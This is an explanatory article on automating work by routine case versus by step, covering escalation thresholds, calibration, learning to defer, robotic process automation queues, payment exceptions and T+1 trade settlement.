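# Dividing work into routine cases and exceptions instead of into steps

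## Dividing a job by step and dividing it by case

In division by case, a machine completes the ordinary units of work alone and people handle the unusual ones. Division by step instead gives the machine some stages of every unit and people the rest. Software robots in offices, payment systems, content moderation on large platforms, and AI agents that hand difficult requests to staff all divide work by case.

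A case is one complete unit of work, such as an invoice, a payment, a reported post or a customer's request. A step, which some writers call a subfunction, is one stage in handling a case, such as reading, checking, deciding or paying. A routine case is one that the system may finish without a person. An exception is a case that needs a person's judgement, whether or not the system recognises this. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person. A system can escalate a routine case, and it can also finish an exception by itself, either wrongly or correctly by luck.

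### An invoice office divided two ways

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a day. To handle one in full, a clerk reads it, matches it against the purchase order and the record of goods received, decides whether the firm owes the money, and pays. This takes six minutes and costs $4 at $40 an hour. A wrong payment costs the firm $40. If clerks did everything, the day's invoices would take 1,000 hours, a full day's work for 125 people.

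If the firm divides the work by step, the machine reads and matches every invoice, a clerk spends two minutes approving each one, and the machine pays it. Approval takes 333 hours a day, which is the work of about 42 clerks, each approving 240 invoices in eight hours.

The firm could instead divide the job by case. The machine reads, matches, approves and pays 96% of the invoices with no person involved, and clerks handle the other 4%, or 400 invoices, in full. At six minutes each, these take 40 hours, which is work for five clerks.

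| | Invoices a clerk sees | Minutes on each | Clerk hours a day | Wages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks do everything | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Division by step | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | $13,333 |
| Division by case | 400 | 6 | 40 | $1,600 |

The table leaves out the price of the machine and, more importantly, the cost of wrong payments. The division with the lower wage bill may not be cheaper overall, because it may let through more wrong payments, and each one costs ten times as much as handling an invoice in full.

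The 4% exception rate in the example is also lower than most firms see. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), a benchmark of accounts-payable departments, puts the average invoice exception rate at 18.4%. At that rate, the clerks in the example would handle 1,840 invoices a day at a cost of $7,360, still a little over half the wage bill of the division by step. Real exceptions probably also take longer than six minutes. The departments surveyed spend 21.9% of staff time dealing with suppliers, and Ardent Partners' analysts attribute a good part of that to exceptions.

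### What each division changes

When the work is divided by step, a clerk sees each invoice, but only for two minutes, after the machine has read and matched it. When it is divided by case, the clerks handle 400 invoices from beginning to end and never see the other 9,600. If the machine pays one of those wrongly, nobody in the office has a reason to look at it unless the supplier complains or someone checks the payments afterwards.

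Dividing the job by case also changes who is responsible for each payment. When clerks approve every invoice, a particular person has approved each payment, even if that person relied on a bad match. When the office divides the work by case, nobody individually approves the 9,600 invoices that the machine pays. Whoever decided that the machine could pay such invoices alone, perhaps the finance director or the team that set up the software, is responsible for all of them. The clerks are responsible for their 400, since they cannot fairly answer for an invoice that never reached them.

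The largest difference is that division by case requires someone or something to sort the invoices first. A firm that divides the job by step decides once that machines read and match invoices and people approve them, so an invoice for a cancelled order takes the same route as one for printer paper. Under division by case, a rule, a model or a person examines each invoice before payment and decides whether it belongs with the 9,600 routine invoices or the 400 exceptions. Often the system estimates the probability that it is right and escalates the invoice if that probability falls below a set threshold.

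A machine can catch some exceptions in the matching, such as a missing order number or a price above the agreed one. Others look like routine invoices. A fraudster may copy a real supplier's invoice and change only the bank account, or a supplier may bill the same delivery twice under two numbers. To spot these, the sorter needs some of the judgement that the firm meant to keep for its clerks. This is the weak point of dividing by case, because recognising a hard exception is often not much easier than resolving it.

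When the job is divided by step, someone still has to notice odd invoices, but the clerk does this while approving each one, so nothing has to pick them out beforehand. People have long and reasonably questioned whether a clerk notices anything by the two-hundredth approval of the day.

### Where the two divisions come from

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", gave the division by case an early name, the "exception principle". In *Shop Management*, first presented as a paper in 1903, Taylor (1911) pitied the manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials or stamps every one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor recommended that the manager instead receive only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or standards, after an assistant has pointed out the exceptions,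 both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager then gets a full view of progress in a few minutes and is free to consider the "broader lines of policy" and judge the important men under him.

Taylor's scheme already has an assistant who sorts by averages and standards. The important difference from the invoice office is that Taylor's manager still receives a summary of every part of the business, with the exceptions marked, whereas the five clerks receive their 400 invoices and nothing about the rest. Taylor's complaint about stamping also applies rather well to the 42 clerks who approve 240 invoices each.

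Taylor also divided work by step, but for a different purpose. In the 1903 version of *Shop Management* he described timing workers by breaking a job into elements. For shovelling earth, for instance, he separated the time to fill the shovel and straighten up from the time to throw one shovelful. He admitted that dividing work so finely looked preposterous at first, but argued that hardly any two jobs in a trade are the same, while all the work in a trade consists of a fairly small number of elements. Fifty or sixty elements would be enough to set the time for many thousands of shovelling jobs.

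Taylor divided jobs into elements to set times and pay, and did not propose giving some of them to a machine. But his reasoning also applies to automation. Steps recur even where cases differ, so a machine that reads invoices is useful even for an invoice unlike any seen before. Division by case instead requires most cases to resemble one another as wholes. An office where every case was peculiar would have no routine cases to automate, but it could still use a machine for the reading. Taylor also excluded mental operations from his method, and approving an invoice is mostly mental work.

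The modern account of division by step comes from research on pilots, controllers and other operators of complex systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A machine can take over any of these to a greater or lesser extent. In the invoice office, the machine acquires information by reading, analyses it by matching, and carries out the action by paying, while the clerk makes the decision.

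A designer who divides a job by step chooses which functions to automate, and in the simplest application the choice is the same for every invoice. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. The two-minute approval, for example, differs from the last two minutes of the old six-minute job because the clerk, who used to read the invoice, now has to judge whether the machine read it correctly.

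### The same contrast in driving

Driving automation offers the clearest comparison, because engineers have written both divisions into one document. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It begins by listing the subtasks of driving in traffic:

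- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings and recognising what is there
- responding to it
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals

Choosing a destination falls outside the list.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed. The driver watches the road and responds to it, supervises the system, and immediately takes over all the driving when necessary. This is a division by step because the person remains the driver at all times, just as the approving clerk has a part in every invoice.

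At Level 4 the car performs the whole driving task, but only inside its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. These can include places, types of road, weather, hours and speeds. One example in the standard is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Inside the domain nobody has to supervise, and a person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger. If something fails, or the car is about to leave its domain, the car itself must reach a stable stop, for example by pulling over and parking. Božović (2026) uses Waymo's cars as the current example of Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

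The standard requires features at Levels 3 and 4 to act as sorters, monitoring the limits of their domain and preventing operation outside it. Features at Levels 1 and 2 need not do this, because the driver determines when engaging the system is appropriate. The sorting continues during the trip. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. It copes with a short stretch of faded lines by other means, such as following the car ahead, but asks the person to take over when the lines disappear for longer. The system therefore has to judge when a departure from the written conditions has become serious.

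SAE calls its levels technical and not legal, but responsibility has tended to follow them. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver stays responsible at Level 2. It gives this as the reason regulators and manufacturers have treated the two levels so differently. The Level 3 systems it describes also show that handing over whole cases is worth little to a buyer if few of the buyer's cases qualify. At Level 3 the car does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Until recently such systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, and they cost €6,000 to €7,000. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models.

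### Nesting one division in the other

A designer chooses which steps to automate and for which cases, and can make the second choice separately for each step. The numbered levels can make these look like alternatives, but SAE International states that the system's role and the conditions under which it plays that role are separate, or "orthogonal", and that the taxonomy combines them into one scale for simplicity. Level 2 features also have limited domains; one might work only on motorways. Some Level 4 vehicles are technically modest. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at that level for decades because their domain is so simple.

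Remote assistance for driverless cars is an example of this. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The car does all the driving, and the person handles only one step, recognizing the object. Remote assistance has become a job with its own training requirements. The AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, has published a best practice covering the qualification and assessment of remote assistants, the design of their interfaces and their well-being.

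The invoice firm could do the same, sorting each invoice again at reading, matching, approving and paying. Suppose the machine escalates 1% of invoices at each of these four steps, independently, and a clerk settles only that step before the invoice continues. No person touches 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the invoices, the same as before. If the machine escalates 5% at each step, that share falls to about 81%, and clerks touch nearly 19% of the invoices, close to the average that Ardent Partners found. Small escalation rates add up over several steps, though less so if the same invoices cause trouble at every one.

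The clerks have less work, however. If each step takes a quarter of the six minutes, 400 escalations of one step each take 10 hours a day instead of 40. That estimate is optimistic, because a clerk who joins halfway has to find out what has happened so far. Skipping this would do no harm in the case of an empty bag in the road, but it might with invoices. One clerk might confirm a supplier's name that the machine could not read, and an hour later another might accept an unfamiliar bank account for the same invoice. Neither would know about the other's question, although the two together would have suggested fraud.

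## How a case is sorted: scope rules, confidence and thresholds

An invoice goes to a clerk if any test marks it as an exception, and otherwise the system handles it. An office can use scope rules to keep whole categories of invoice out of automatic processing, validation to catch missing or conflicting data, and a confidence test to flag invoices where the system's estimated chance of being right is too low.

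### What each test can detect

The invoice firm might send its clerks every invoice above $5,000, every credit note and every invoice from abroad. These scope rules state the conditions under which the machine may act alone, like the operational design domain of a driverless car. They need no estimate of probability, the machine can apply them before doing any other work, and an auditor can check afterwards whether it followed them. But a scope rule depends only on the fields it names. A supplier who knows the limit can avoid review by billing a $9,000 job as two invoices of $4,500. The rule also catches plenty of ordinary bills, such as the same large warehouse rent every month. Each of these is a needless escalation, meaning a routine case sent to a person.

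Validation checks whether the data in a case agree with each other and with the firm's records. An invoice fails if it has no order number, if its lines do not add up to its total, or if it charges for forty chairs when the warehouse recorded thirty. These checks catch contradictions even in kinds of invoice that nobody anticipated, but they miss errors that agree with the records. If a buyer orders the wrong chairs and the warehouse accepts them, the order, receipt and invoice all match. A failure also gives little idea of how serious the problem is, since a missing order number may mean fraud or a typing slip.

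A confidence test can pick out a case that breaks no rule and contains no contradiction, such as an invoice with a smudged digit that might be a 3 or an 8. But whatever makes the system's decision wrong can also make its confidence estimate wrong. The fraudster's copied invoice resembles hundreds of genuine ones, and the system may assign 99% confidence to paying it. If the system pays, the invoice is a missed exception, meaning an exception that the system handled as routine.

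A confidence test also requires the firm to decide how sure is sure enough.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's decision on an invoice is right, c_l the labour cost of escalating it, and c_w the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose for now that clerks make no mistakes. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l whatever p may be. Acting alone is at least as cheap when

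(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, or p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the system's estimates of p are accurate. In the invoice office an escalation costs $4 and a wrong payment $40, so the threshold is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. Acting on an invoice with p = 0.96 has an expected cost of $1.60, less than the $4 escalation. At p = 0.80 the expected cost is $8, so escalating is cheaper.

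The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would stay at 0.90 if wages and the cost of a wrong payment both doubled. A more accurate system has the same threshold, but more of its cases will clear it.

### Chow's reject option

This rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints the two papers behind it, both by the engineer C. K. Chow. In the first, from 1957, Chow studied how a machine should identify numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques when the print has deteriorated or the reading device is noisy. The machine could name a character or reject it. One simple test would reject a character whenever the second-best match was too close to the best.

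Chow then derived a more general rule by assigning a penalty to every outcome. A misreading had a higher penalty than a reject, and a reject had a higher penalty than a correct reading. Penalties could also differ between misreadings, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The best machine calculates the expected penalty for each possible answer and for rejecting, then chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty.

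The second paper, from 1970, treats all errors as equally costly, which gives a much simpler rule. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its best answer is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

If a correct reading costs nothing, t equals c_l/c_w and the rule matches the one derived above for invoices. Rejected characters went to "exceptional handling", Chow's term for a second scan or inspection by a person.

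Chow also noted that rejecting cases can cost so much that it is never worthwhile. When there are two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half. So if having a person handle an invoice costs more than half as much as a wrong decision, the firm should let the machine decide whether to pay or refuse every invoice, even when it is close to guessing.

### When clerks make mistakes too

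Suppose the clerks get 5% of the escalated invoices wrong. Each escalation then costs $4 in labour plus an expected 0.05 × $40 = $2 in errors, so the threshold falls to 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a small language model that can pass a query to a larger one. The threshold is q − c_l/c_w, where q is the probability that the reviewer is right, c_l is the cost of the review and c_w is the cost of an error. Here that is 0.95 − 4/40 = 0.85.

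The 5% has to be the clerks' error rate on the invoices that the system escalates. A firm that measured its clerks when they handled every invoice would know only their average error rate over all 10,000, and the escalated invoices are probably harder. If clerks get 20% of the escalated invoices wrong, the threshold drops to 0.70.

In Shaikh's computer simulation, a small model escalated 40% of queries to a larger model, which was assumed to be right 90% of the time, whatever the query. Together the two models reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 90.1% when every query went to the larger model. Shaikh advises giving no weight to this apparent gain, because it depends on the larger model being as reliable on hard queries as on easy ones and might disappear under a more realistic assumption.

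### Why one threshold does not suit every case

If a wrong payment costs $4,000 instead of $40, and clerks make no errors, the threshold rises to 1 − 4/4,000 = 0.999. If the firm kept a threshold of 0.90 for all invoices, it would accept an expected loss of up to $400 on a large invoice to save $4 of a clerk's time. If it used 0.999 for all of them, it would spend $4 of a clerk's time on small invoices to avoid expected losses as small as a few cents. The firm should therefore set the threshold separately for each case, based on what an error would cost. A scope rule that escalates every invoice above a certain amount is a rough way of doing this.

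Clerks' mistakes matter much more when an error is expensive. If clerks get 5% of cases wrong, the threshold for a $4,000 error is 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949, so a machine with 96% confidence should keep the case because the clerk is more likely to be wrong. The firm would do better to improve the check. If two people spend half an hour each on the invoice, at a total cost of $40, and get only one in a thousand wrong, an escalation costs $44 including expected errors, and the threshold rises to 0.989.

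Which error the system makes can also matter. Suppose that paying an invoice the firm does not owe costs $40, but refusing one it does owe costs only $10, because the supplier complains and the firm then pays. Sending an invoice to a clerk who makes no mistakes costs $4. If the probability that the firm owes the money is 0.70, paying has an expected cost of $12 and refusing has an expected cost of $7, so the system should send the invoice to the clerk. It should pay when the probability is above 0.90, refuse when it is below 0.40, and send only the invoices in between to the clerk.

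### Share automated against error rate

Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but sends more cases to people. Chow calculated this trade-off for a machine that tells two equally common kinds of pattern apart by a single measurement. The measurements for each kind follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If the two averages lie s standard deviations apart, and k = ln(1/t − 1)/s, then

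- the share of all cases that the machine gets wrong is Φ(−s/2 − k)
- the share it escalates is Φ(−s/2 + k) − Φ(−s/2 − k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 decisions a day, with s = 4 and faultless clerks. A real office would not have equal numbers of good and bad invoices, so the figures illustrate the shape of the trade-off and should not be read as a forecast.

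| Threshold | Decisions automated | Wrong decisions | Daily cost if an error costs $40 | Daily cost if an error costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no escalation) | 10,000 | 228 | $9,100 | $910,000 |
| 0.80 | 9,604 | 95 | $5,400 | $381,000 |
| 0.90 | 9,320 | 54 | $4,900 | $219,000 |
| 0.99 | 8,035 | 8 | $8,200 | $41,000 |
| 0.999 | 6,078 | 1 | $15,700 | $20,000 |

The first escalations prevent the most errors per case. Compared with no escalation, a threshold of 0.80 sends 396 cases to clerks and prevents 133 errors, or one for every three cases. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 sends them another 1,957 cases and prevents about seven more errors, or one for about every 270 cases.

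Chow proved that this pattern is general. If the threshold is 1 − t, raising it slightly escalates cases that the machine would have gotten wrong at a rate of t. At 0.90, ten more escalations prevent about one error. Those ten escalations cost $40, so 0.90 is the cheapest threshold when an error also costs $40. Chow also showed that the error rate among the cases the machine keeps can never exceed t. It is usually far lower, because most cases clear the threshold by a wide margin. At 0.90 the limit is 10%, but only 54 of the 9,320 automated decisions in the table are wrong, about 0.6%.

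The straight-through rate, the share of cases finished without manual work, is not very informative by itself, because any firm can raise it to 100% by lowering the confidence threshold far enough.

Chow also found a way to estimate the error rate without looking for errors, which he described as extremely costly and time-consuming to find. In the simplest version, the office adds up 1 − p, the machine's estimated chance of being wrong, over all the automated cases. If the machine paid 1,000 invoices at p = 0.99, about ten should be wrong. This saves a great deal of checking, but it works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate.

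### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system decides 1,000 invoices with a confidence of 0.90 each, about 900 of those decisions are correct.

Suppose instead that the system overstates every probability by the same amount, μ. It then escalates a case only when the true probability, p, is below the threshold minus μ. With a threshold of 0.90 and an overstatement of 0.05, it keeps every invoice whose true probability is at least 0.85. If it understates by 0.05, it escalates every invoice whose true probability is below 0.95. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

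When an invoice error costs $40, a small bias is fairly cheap, because the misplaced cases all lie near the threshold, where acting and escalating cost almost the same. If 100 invoices lie in each percentage point below 0.90, an overstatement of 0.05 wrongly automates 500 of them, at an average extra cost of $1 each. Doubling the bias wrongly automates 1,000 at an average of $2 each, so the extra cost rises from $500 to $2,000. The same bias is much more serious when an error costs $4,000. If the true probability of being correct is 0.96, a system that overstates by 0.05 rates the case as certain, and acting on it has an expected cost of $160, compared with $4 for a faultless clerk.

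A firm that knows the bias can correct for it by moving the threshold, but the bias is rarely uniform. In the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, it varied with the model and the task. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the invoice system overstated its confidence by 0.05 on handwritten invoices and understated it by 0.05 on printed ones, the office could set the threshold at 0.95 for handwritten invoices and 0.85 for printed ones, so that both corresponded to a true probability of 0.90.

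A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for sorting cases. A system that gets 9,600 of 10,000 invoices right and assigns every one a confidence of 0.96 is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.90 it would automate them all, and its 400 errors would cost $16,000. A second system with the same overall accuracy might assign 0.99 to 9,600 invoices and 0.24 to the other 400, and also be perfectly calibrated. At the same threshold, it would escalate the 400 for $1,600 and make 96 errors among the rest, which would cost $3,840, for a total of $5,440.

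For this reason Shaikh recommends judging a system by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. The system that reports 0.96 for everything scores about 0.038, while the one that separates the doubtful invoices scores about 0.017. Expected calibration error, another common measure, is only the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy, so both systems would score a perfect zero. A small calibration error therefore does not prove that a system is safe, although a large one does indicate a problem.

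Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra cost that poor estimates can cause. With the cost-minimising threshold, the extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. If an error costs $40 and the average gap is 0.03, the extra cost is at most $1.20 per invoice.

The most damaging cases are those on which the system is confident and wrong. Shaikh altered the simulation so that some queries the small model would get wrong had the same signals as queries it would get right. With no such queries, the system was right 95.2% of the time and escalated 47% of queries. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell to 85.7% and escalations fell to 37%. A manager watching the queue would have seen the workload shrink as the system got worse. No threshold could have caught those failures, because their scores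 didn't distinguish them from correct cases.

A system can also estimate its confidence too early. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model received a new piece of evidence at each of 40 steps. One rule compared handing the query over immediately with finishing alone, ignoring the chance that later evidence would settle the matter, and it escalated 62% of queries at the first step. A rule that took later evidence into account escalated 40% in total, was more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%) and cost less. Since reading and matching an invoice by machine costs almost nothing, the invoice office would usually do best to finish both before applying the confidence test. It can still apply scope rules at the start.

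### Learning to defer

The calculations so far use the same error rate for every clerk on every case. In practice, some invoices are hard for the machine but easy for a person, and others are hard for both.

Suppose the machine has a 0.80 probability of being right on each of two invoices, a clerk's review costs $4, and an error costs $40. The first invoice has a coffee stain over the total, and a clerk who reads it will be right 99% of the time. The second depends on an obscure tax rule, and clerks get such cases right only 60% of the time. If the machine keeps either invoice, the expected cost is $8. Escalating the stained one costs $4 plus 0.01 × $40, or $4.40, so the clerk should have it. Escalating the tax case costs $4 plus 0.40 × $40, or $20, so the machine should keep it. The threshold formula is still q − c_l/c_w, but q, the clerk's probability of being right, now varies from case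 to case. The threshold is therefore 0.89 for the stained invoice and 0.50 for the tax case.

Researchers call this approach learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set it out in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from examples of an expert's decisions. The system learns both a classifier, which makes the decisions, and a rejector, which chooses the cases to hand over to the expert. Training them together lets the classifier be fitted to the cases it will keep, since its mistakes on the others do no harm.

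The goal in training the classifier and rejector is to minimise the system's total mistakes, including the expert's mistakes on the cases handed over. This total is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a single case moves between the classifier and the expert. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat the task as a choice among actions with different penalties, where the actions are the possible answers plus handing the case over. They replace the total with a smoother quantity, a generalisation of the loss function commonly used to train classifiers. They prove that it is consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best combination of classifier and rejector.

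The method needs records of what people decided on every kind of case. A firm that is only now automating may have years of these records. Once the system is running, clerks decide only the invoices it escalates, so the firm gets no new records of how they would handle the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem for a language model whose way of responding is fixed. The system learns when to defer while it works, from human answers that arrive late and only for the cases it handed over.

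### When reviewers' time runs out

Both the simple threshold and basic learning to defer assume that a person is available whenever the system escalates. The office's five clerks can handle 400 invoices a day. At a threshold of 0.90, the system in the table escalates 680 of its 10,000 decisions, which would need more than eight clerks. With only five, the firm should escalate the 400 or so cases where a clerk prevents the most expected loss. In the table, this means lowering the threshold to about 0.80. A case just below that threshold carries an expected loss of $8, while reviewing it costs $4 in wages, so the firm would save money by hiring more clerks.

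Whether a case is worth escalating therefore depends partly on how busy the clerks are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for this by letting the penalty for deferring in its model change with the state of the system. It also describes work by Alves and colleagues (2024), who assign cases among several experts, each with a workload limit, using earlier estimates of how often each expert errs.

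Workload can also change how accurate reviewers are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases the decision to hand over the next image partly on how much work the reviewer has already done. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum for the reviewer's share of the work, and the system learns a policy within those limits. It might send an image to the reviewer early in a session but handle a similar one itself later, if the reviewer's accuracy has dropped.

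## Exception queues in software robots and payment processing

Banks and offices divided work into routine cases and exceptions long before their systems could estimate their own chance of being right. Software robots and payment systems still sort cases mostly by validation checks and by rules about which cases they may handle. A case that fails a check goes into an exception queue, where it waits for a person.

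### A phone number in a robot's queue

Robotic process automation is software that follows a script to operate other programs through their screens, much as a clerk would. *Business Exception Vs Application Exception*, from UiPath, one of the large suppliers, describes a project that copies phone numbers from an employee database into a financial application. The project creates one queue item for each number, so each item is a case.

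A fresh item has the status New. When a robot picks it up, the status changes to In Progress. The robot finds the phone number field in the financial application and types the number in. If the application accepts the number, the script marks the item Successful and no person sees it.

If the financial application instead freezes and the robot cannot find the field, UiPath calls the failure an application exception, meaning a technical fault. The application may unfreeze, so another attempt may work. Orchestrator, the program that manages the queues, puts the item back in its queue if the designer has switched on automatic retries.

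If someone mistypes a number and leaves out a digit, the result is a business exception, meaning that data the job depends on are incomplete or missing. The application would reject the number again on a second attempt, so by default Orchestrator does not retry.

Suppose the project has 10,000 numbers to enter and the application freezes at random on 2% of attempts. About 200 numbers fail the first time, about four of those fail again on a retry, and a second retry almost certainly clears the rest. If instead 200 numbers are missing a digit, retrying them twice adds 400 attempts and all 200 still fail. Retries also help less when the freezes are not random, because every attempt made during an hour-long outage fails.

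Retrying is also riskier for some jobs than for others. Entering a phone number twice does no harm. But if a robot sends a payment and the program freezes before confirming it, a retry could pay the supplier twice. A payment robot therefore has to check whether the first attempt went through before trying again.

A failed item does not reach a person automatically. The designer can make the script record a message or show one on a screen, and staff can assign a reviewer to the item. The reviewer can mark the item as verified, which prevents further retries, or retry it, which creates a new item. Before anyone retries the item with the short phone number, somebody has to find the missing digit and correct the database.

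### Why a payment stops

Straight-through processing means handling a transaction from start to finish without manual work. Cognizant's *How banks can turn the ISO 20022 delay into opportunity with AI* (2026) traces the path of a payment through a large bank. The payment may start in a customer's app, enter the bank's payment hub, pass through sanctions and fraud controls, and be converted to the message format of a particular payment scheme. It may then travel through a correspondent bank, which passes payments between banks that have no direct connection, before settling.

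Each bank can measure the straight-through rate only for its own part of this path. If three banks in a chain each process 97% of payments without manual work, and their problems are unrelated, about 91% of payments need no manual work at any of the three.

Many payments stop because a code is missing or unreadable. Staff at BNY, a large American bank, used to correct thousands of missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields a day, according to a Microsoft article about the bank.

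Addresses written as free text cause similar trouble, since a clerk can often work out the country when a program cannot. ISO 20022, the newer standard for payment messages, has separate fields for town and country, but banks can adopt the format and still enter addresses as free text. Swift runs the network that carries most messages between banks about international payments. In March 2026, its *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (2026) put the share of payment messages with unstructured addresses at about 65%. Swift planned to stop accepting such addresses in November 2026 and require at least the town and country in their own fields.

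Swift has since postponed the change because institutions in every region could not meet the deadline. The Paypers' *Swift extends ISO 20022 structured address deadline* reports that new timing should follow by December 2026. A strict rule like this creates exceptions at first and prevents them only later. J.P. Morgan's *Adoption of Cross Border Payments and Reporting (CBPR+) Hybrid Address* warned clients that payments without the required details might be rejected or delayed, and told them to collect any missing towns and country codes from their payees.

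A payment can be held even when its details are complete. A bank may hold any payment above a certain value, or in a currency that it does not process automatically. These are scope rules like the invoice office's $5,000 limit. Sanctions screening compares the names and places in a payment with lists of people, companies and countries under sanctions, and holds possible matches. Many innocent people share a name with someone on a list, so most of the work is telling them apart from the people listed.

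The reason a payment stopped determines what the person handling it has to do. In a repair queue, a clerk corrects or completes the data. In a review queue, someone decides whether the bank is allowed to send the payment, even if its data is correct. Some payments need both, and the order matters. If a clerk fills in a missing country code, the bank has to screen the payment again, because the new code may bring it under sanctions.

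According to Swift's *Spotlight on Speed*, half of the payments on its network reach the receiving bank within 40 seconds and three quarters within 10 minutes. Getting from the receiving bank to the customer's account takes up 80% of the average payment's total time. Not all of that delay is manual work, but investigating delayed payments costs the industry more than $1.6 billion a year, according to a Swift estimate that Cognizant cites.

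### Settling trades in one day

On 28 May 2024, the United States shortened the settlement of most share trades, the exchange of securities for money, from two business days after the trade to one, known as T+1. This left firms one less business day to deal with exceptions.

DTCC, the company that clears and settles most American share trades, publishes the affirmation rate, which is the percentage of transactions affirmed by 9 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the trade. After an institution such as a pension fund trades, its broker sends a confirmation, and the institution or its agent affirms that the details are right. The rate was 73% at the end of January 2024. On 29 May, the second day of the new settlement cycle, DTCC (2024) reported 94.55%. The latest figure, in DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026), is 94.80% for April 2026. Nearly all of the gain since January 2024 therefore came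 by the second day of the new cycle. DTCC handles about 3.02 million confirmations on an average day, so if the rate applies to all of them, some 157,000 a day miss the cutoff.

The rate varies greatly with who does the affirming:

| Who affirms the trade | Share of eligible volume | Affirmed by 9 p.m. | Affirmed by midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime broker (a bank that services investment funds) | 60% | 98% | 99% |
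| Automatic, after a central match | 11% | 97% | 97% |
| Custodian (a bank that holds the investor's securities) | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| Custodian or investment manager | 19% | 87% | 89% |

The two routes in the lower half of the table handle 29% of the volume but account for about three quarters of the trades that miss the cutoff, based on these rounded figures.

The affirmation rate includes trades that an employee affirms by hand before the cutoff, so it is not quite a straight-through rate. An affirmed trade can also fail to settle if the seller does not have the shares to deliver. The share of trades failing to settle rose slightly between May 2024 and April 2026, from 2.00% to 2.14% at DTCC's clearing house and from 2.83% to 3.01% at its depository, even though trades were affirmed more punctually. The faster cycle did not necessarily cause the increase, because trading volumes and other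 things also changed over those two years.

From 11 October 2027, the European Union will also require trades executed on trading venues to have an intended settlement date no later than the first business day after trading, under *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025). The regulation exempts some transactions, such as privately negotiated trades and properly documented securities loans and repurchase agreements.

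The supporting rules are meant to prevent exceptions. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, proposed that firms exchange trade details on the day of the trade in machine-readable formats, as Markets Media's *ESMA Proposes Settlement Reforms for T+1* (2025) reported. ESMA also proposed that settlement systems offer automatic partial settlement, which delivers whatever shares the seller has when some are missing. The European Commission has since adopted a regulation based on ESMA's report. Most of it applies from 7 December 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulations on amending RTS under CSDR* (2026). In *T+1 in Europe*, Societe Generale tells its clients to complete allocations and confirmations by 23:00 Central European Time on the day of the trade.

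On DTCC's matching platform in April 2026, the two sides agreed the details of 97.27% of trades in Europe, the Middle East and Africa on the same day, close to the 98.39% in the Americas. These figures cover only firms that use the platform, which are probably better prepared than others.

### Wrong items that pass every check

All of these systems flag a case as an exception only when it fails a check, so they miss items that are well formed but wrong.

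Suppose the employee database contains a phone number with two digits swapped. The number has the right length, the financial application accepts it, and the script marks the item Successful. UiPath lets staff assign a reviewer only to items that have failed or that a robot has abandoned, so they can't use the queue's review process to catch the error. Someone will find it when they try to call the employee, or during an audit in which a person checks a random sample of automated cases.

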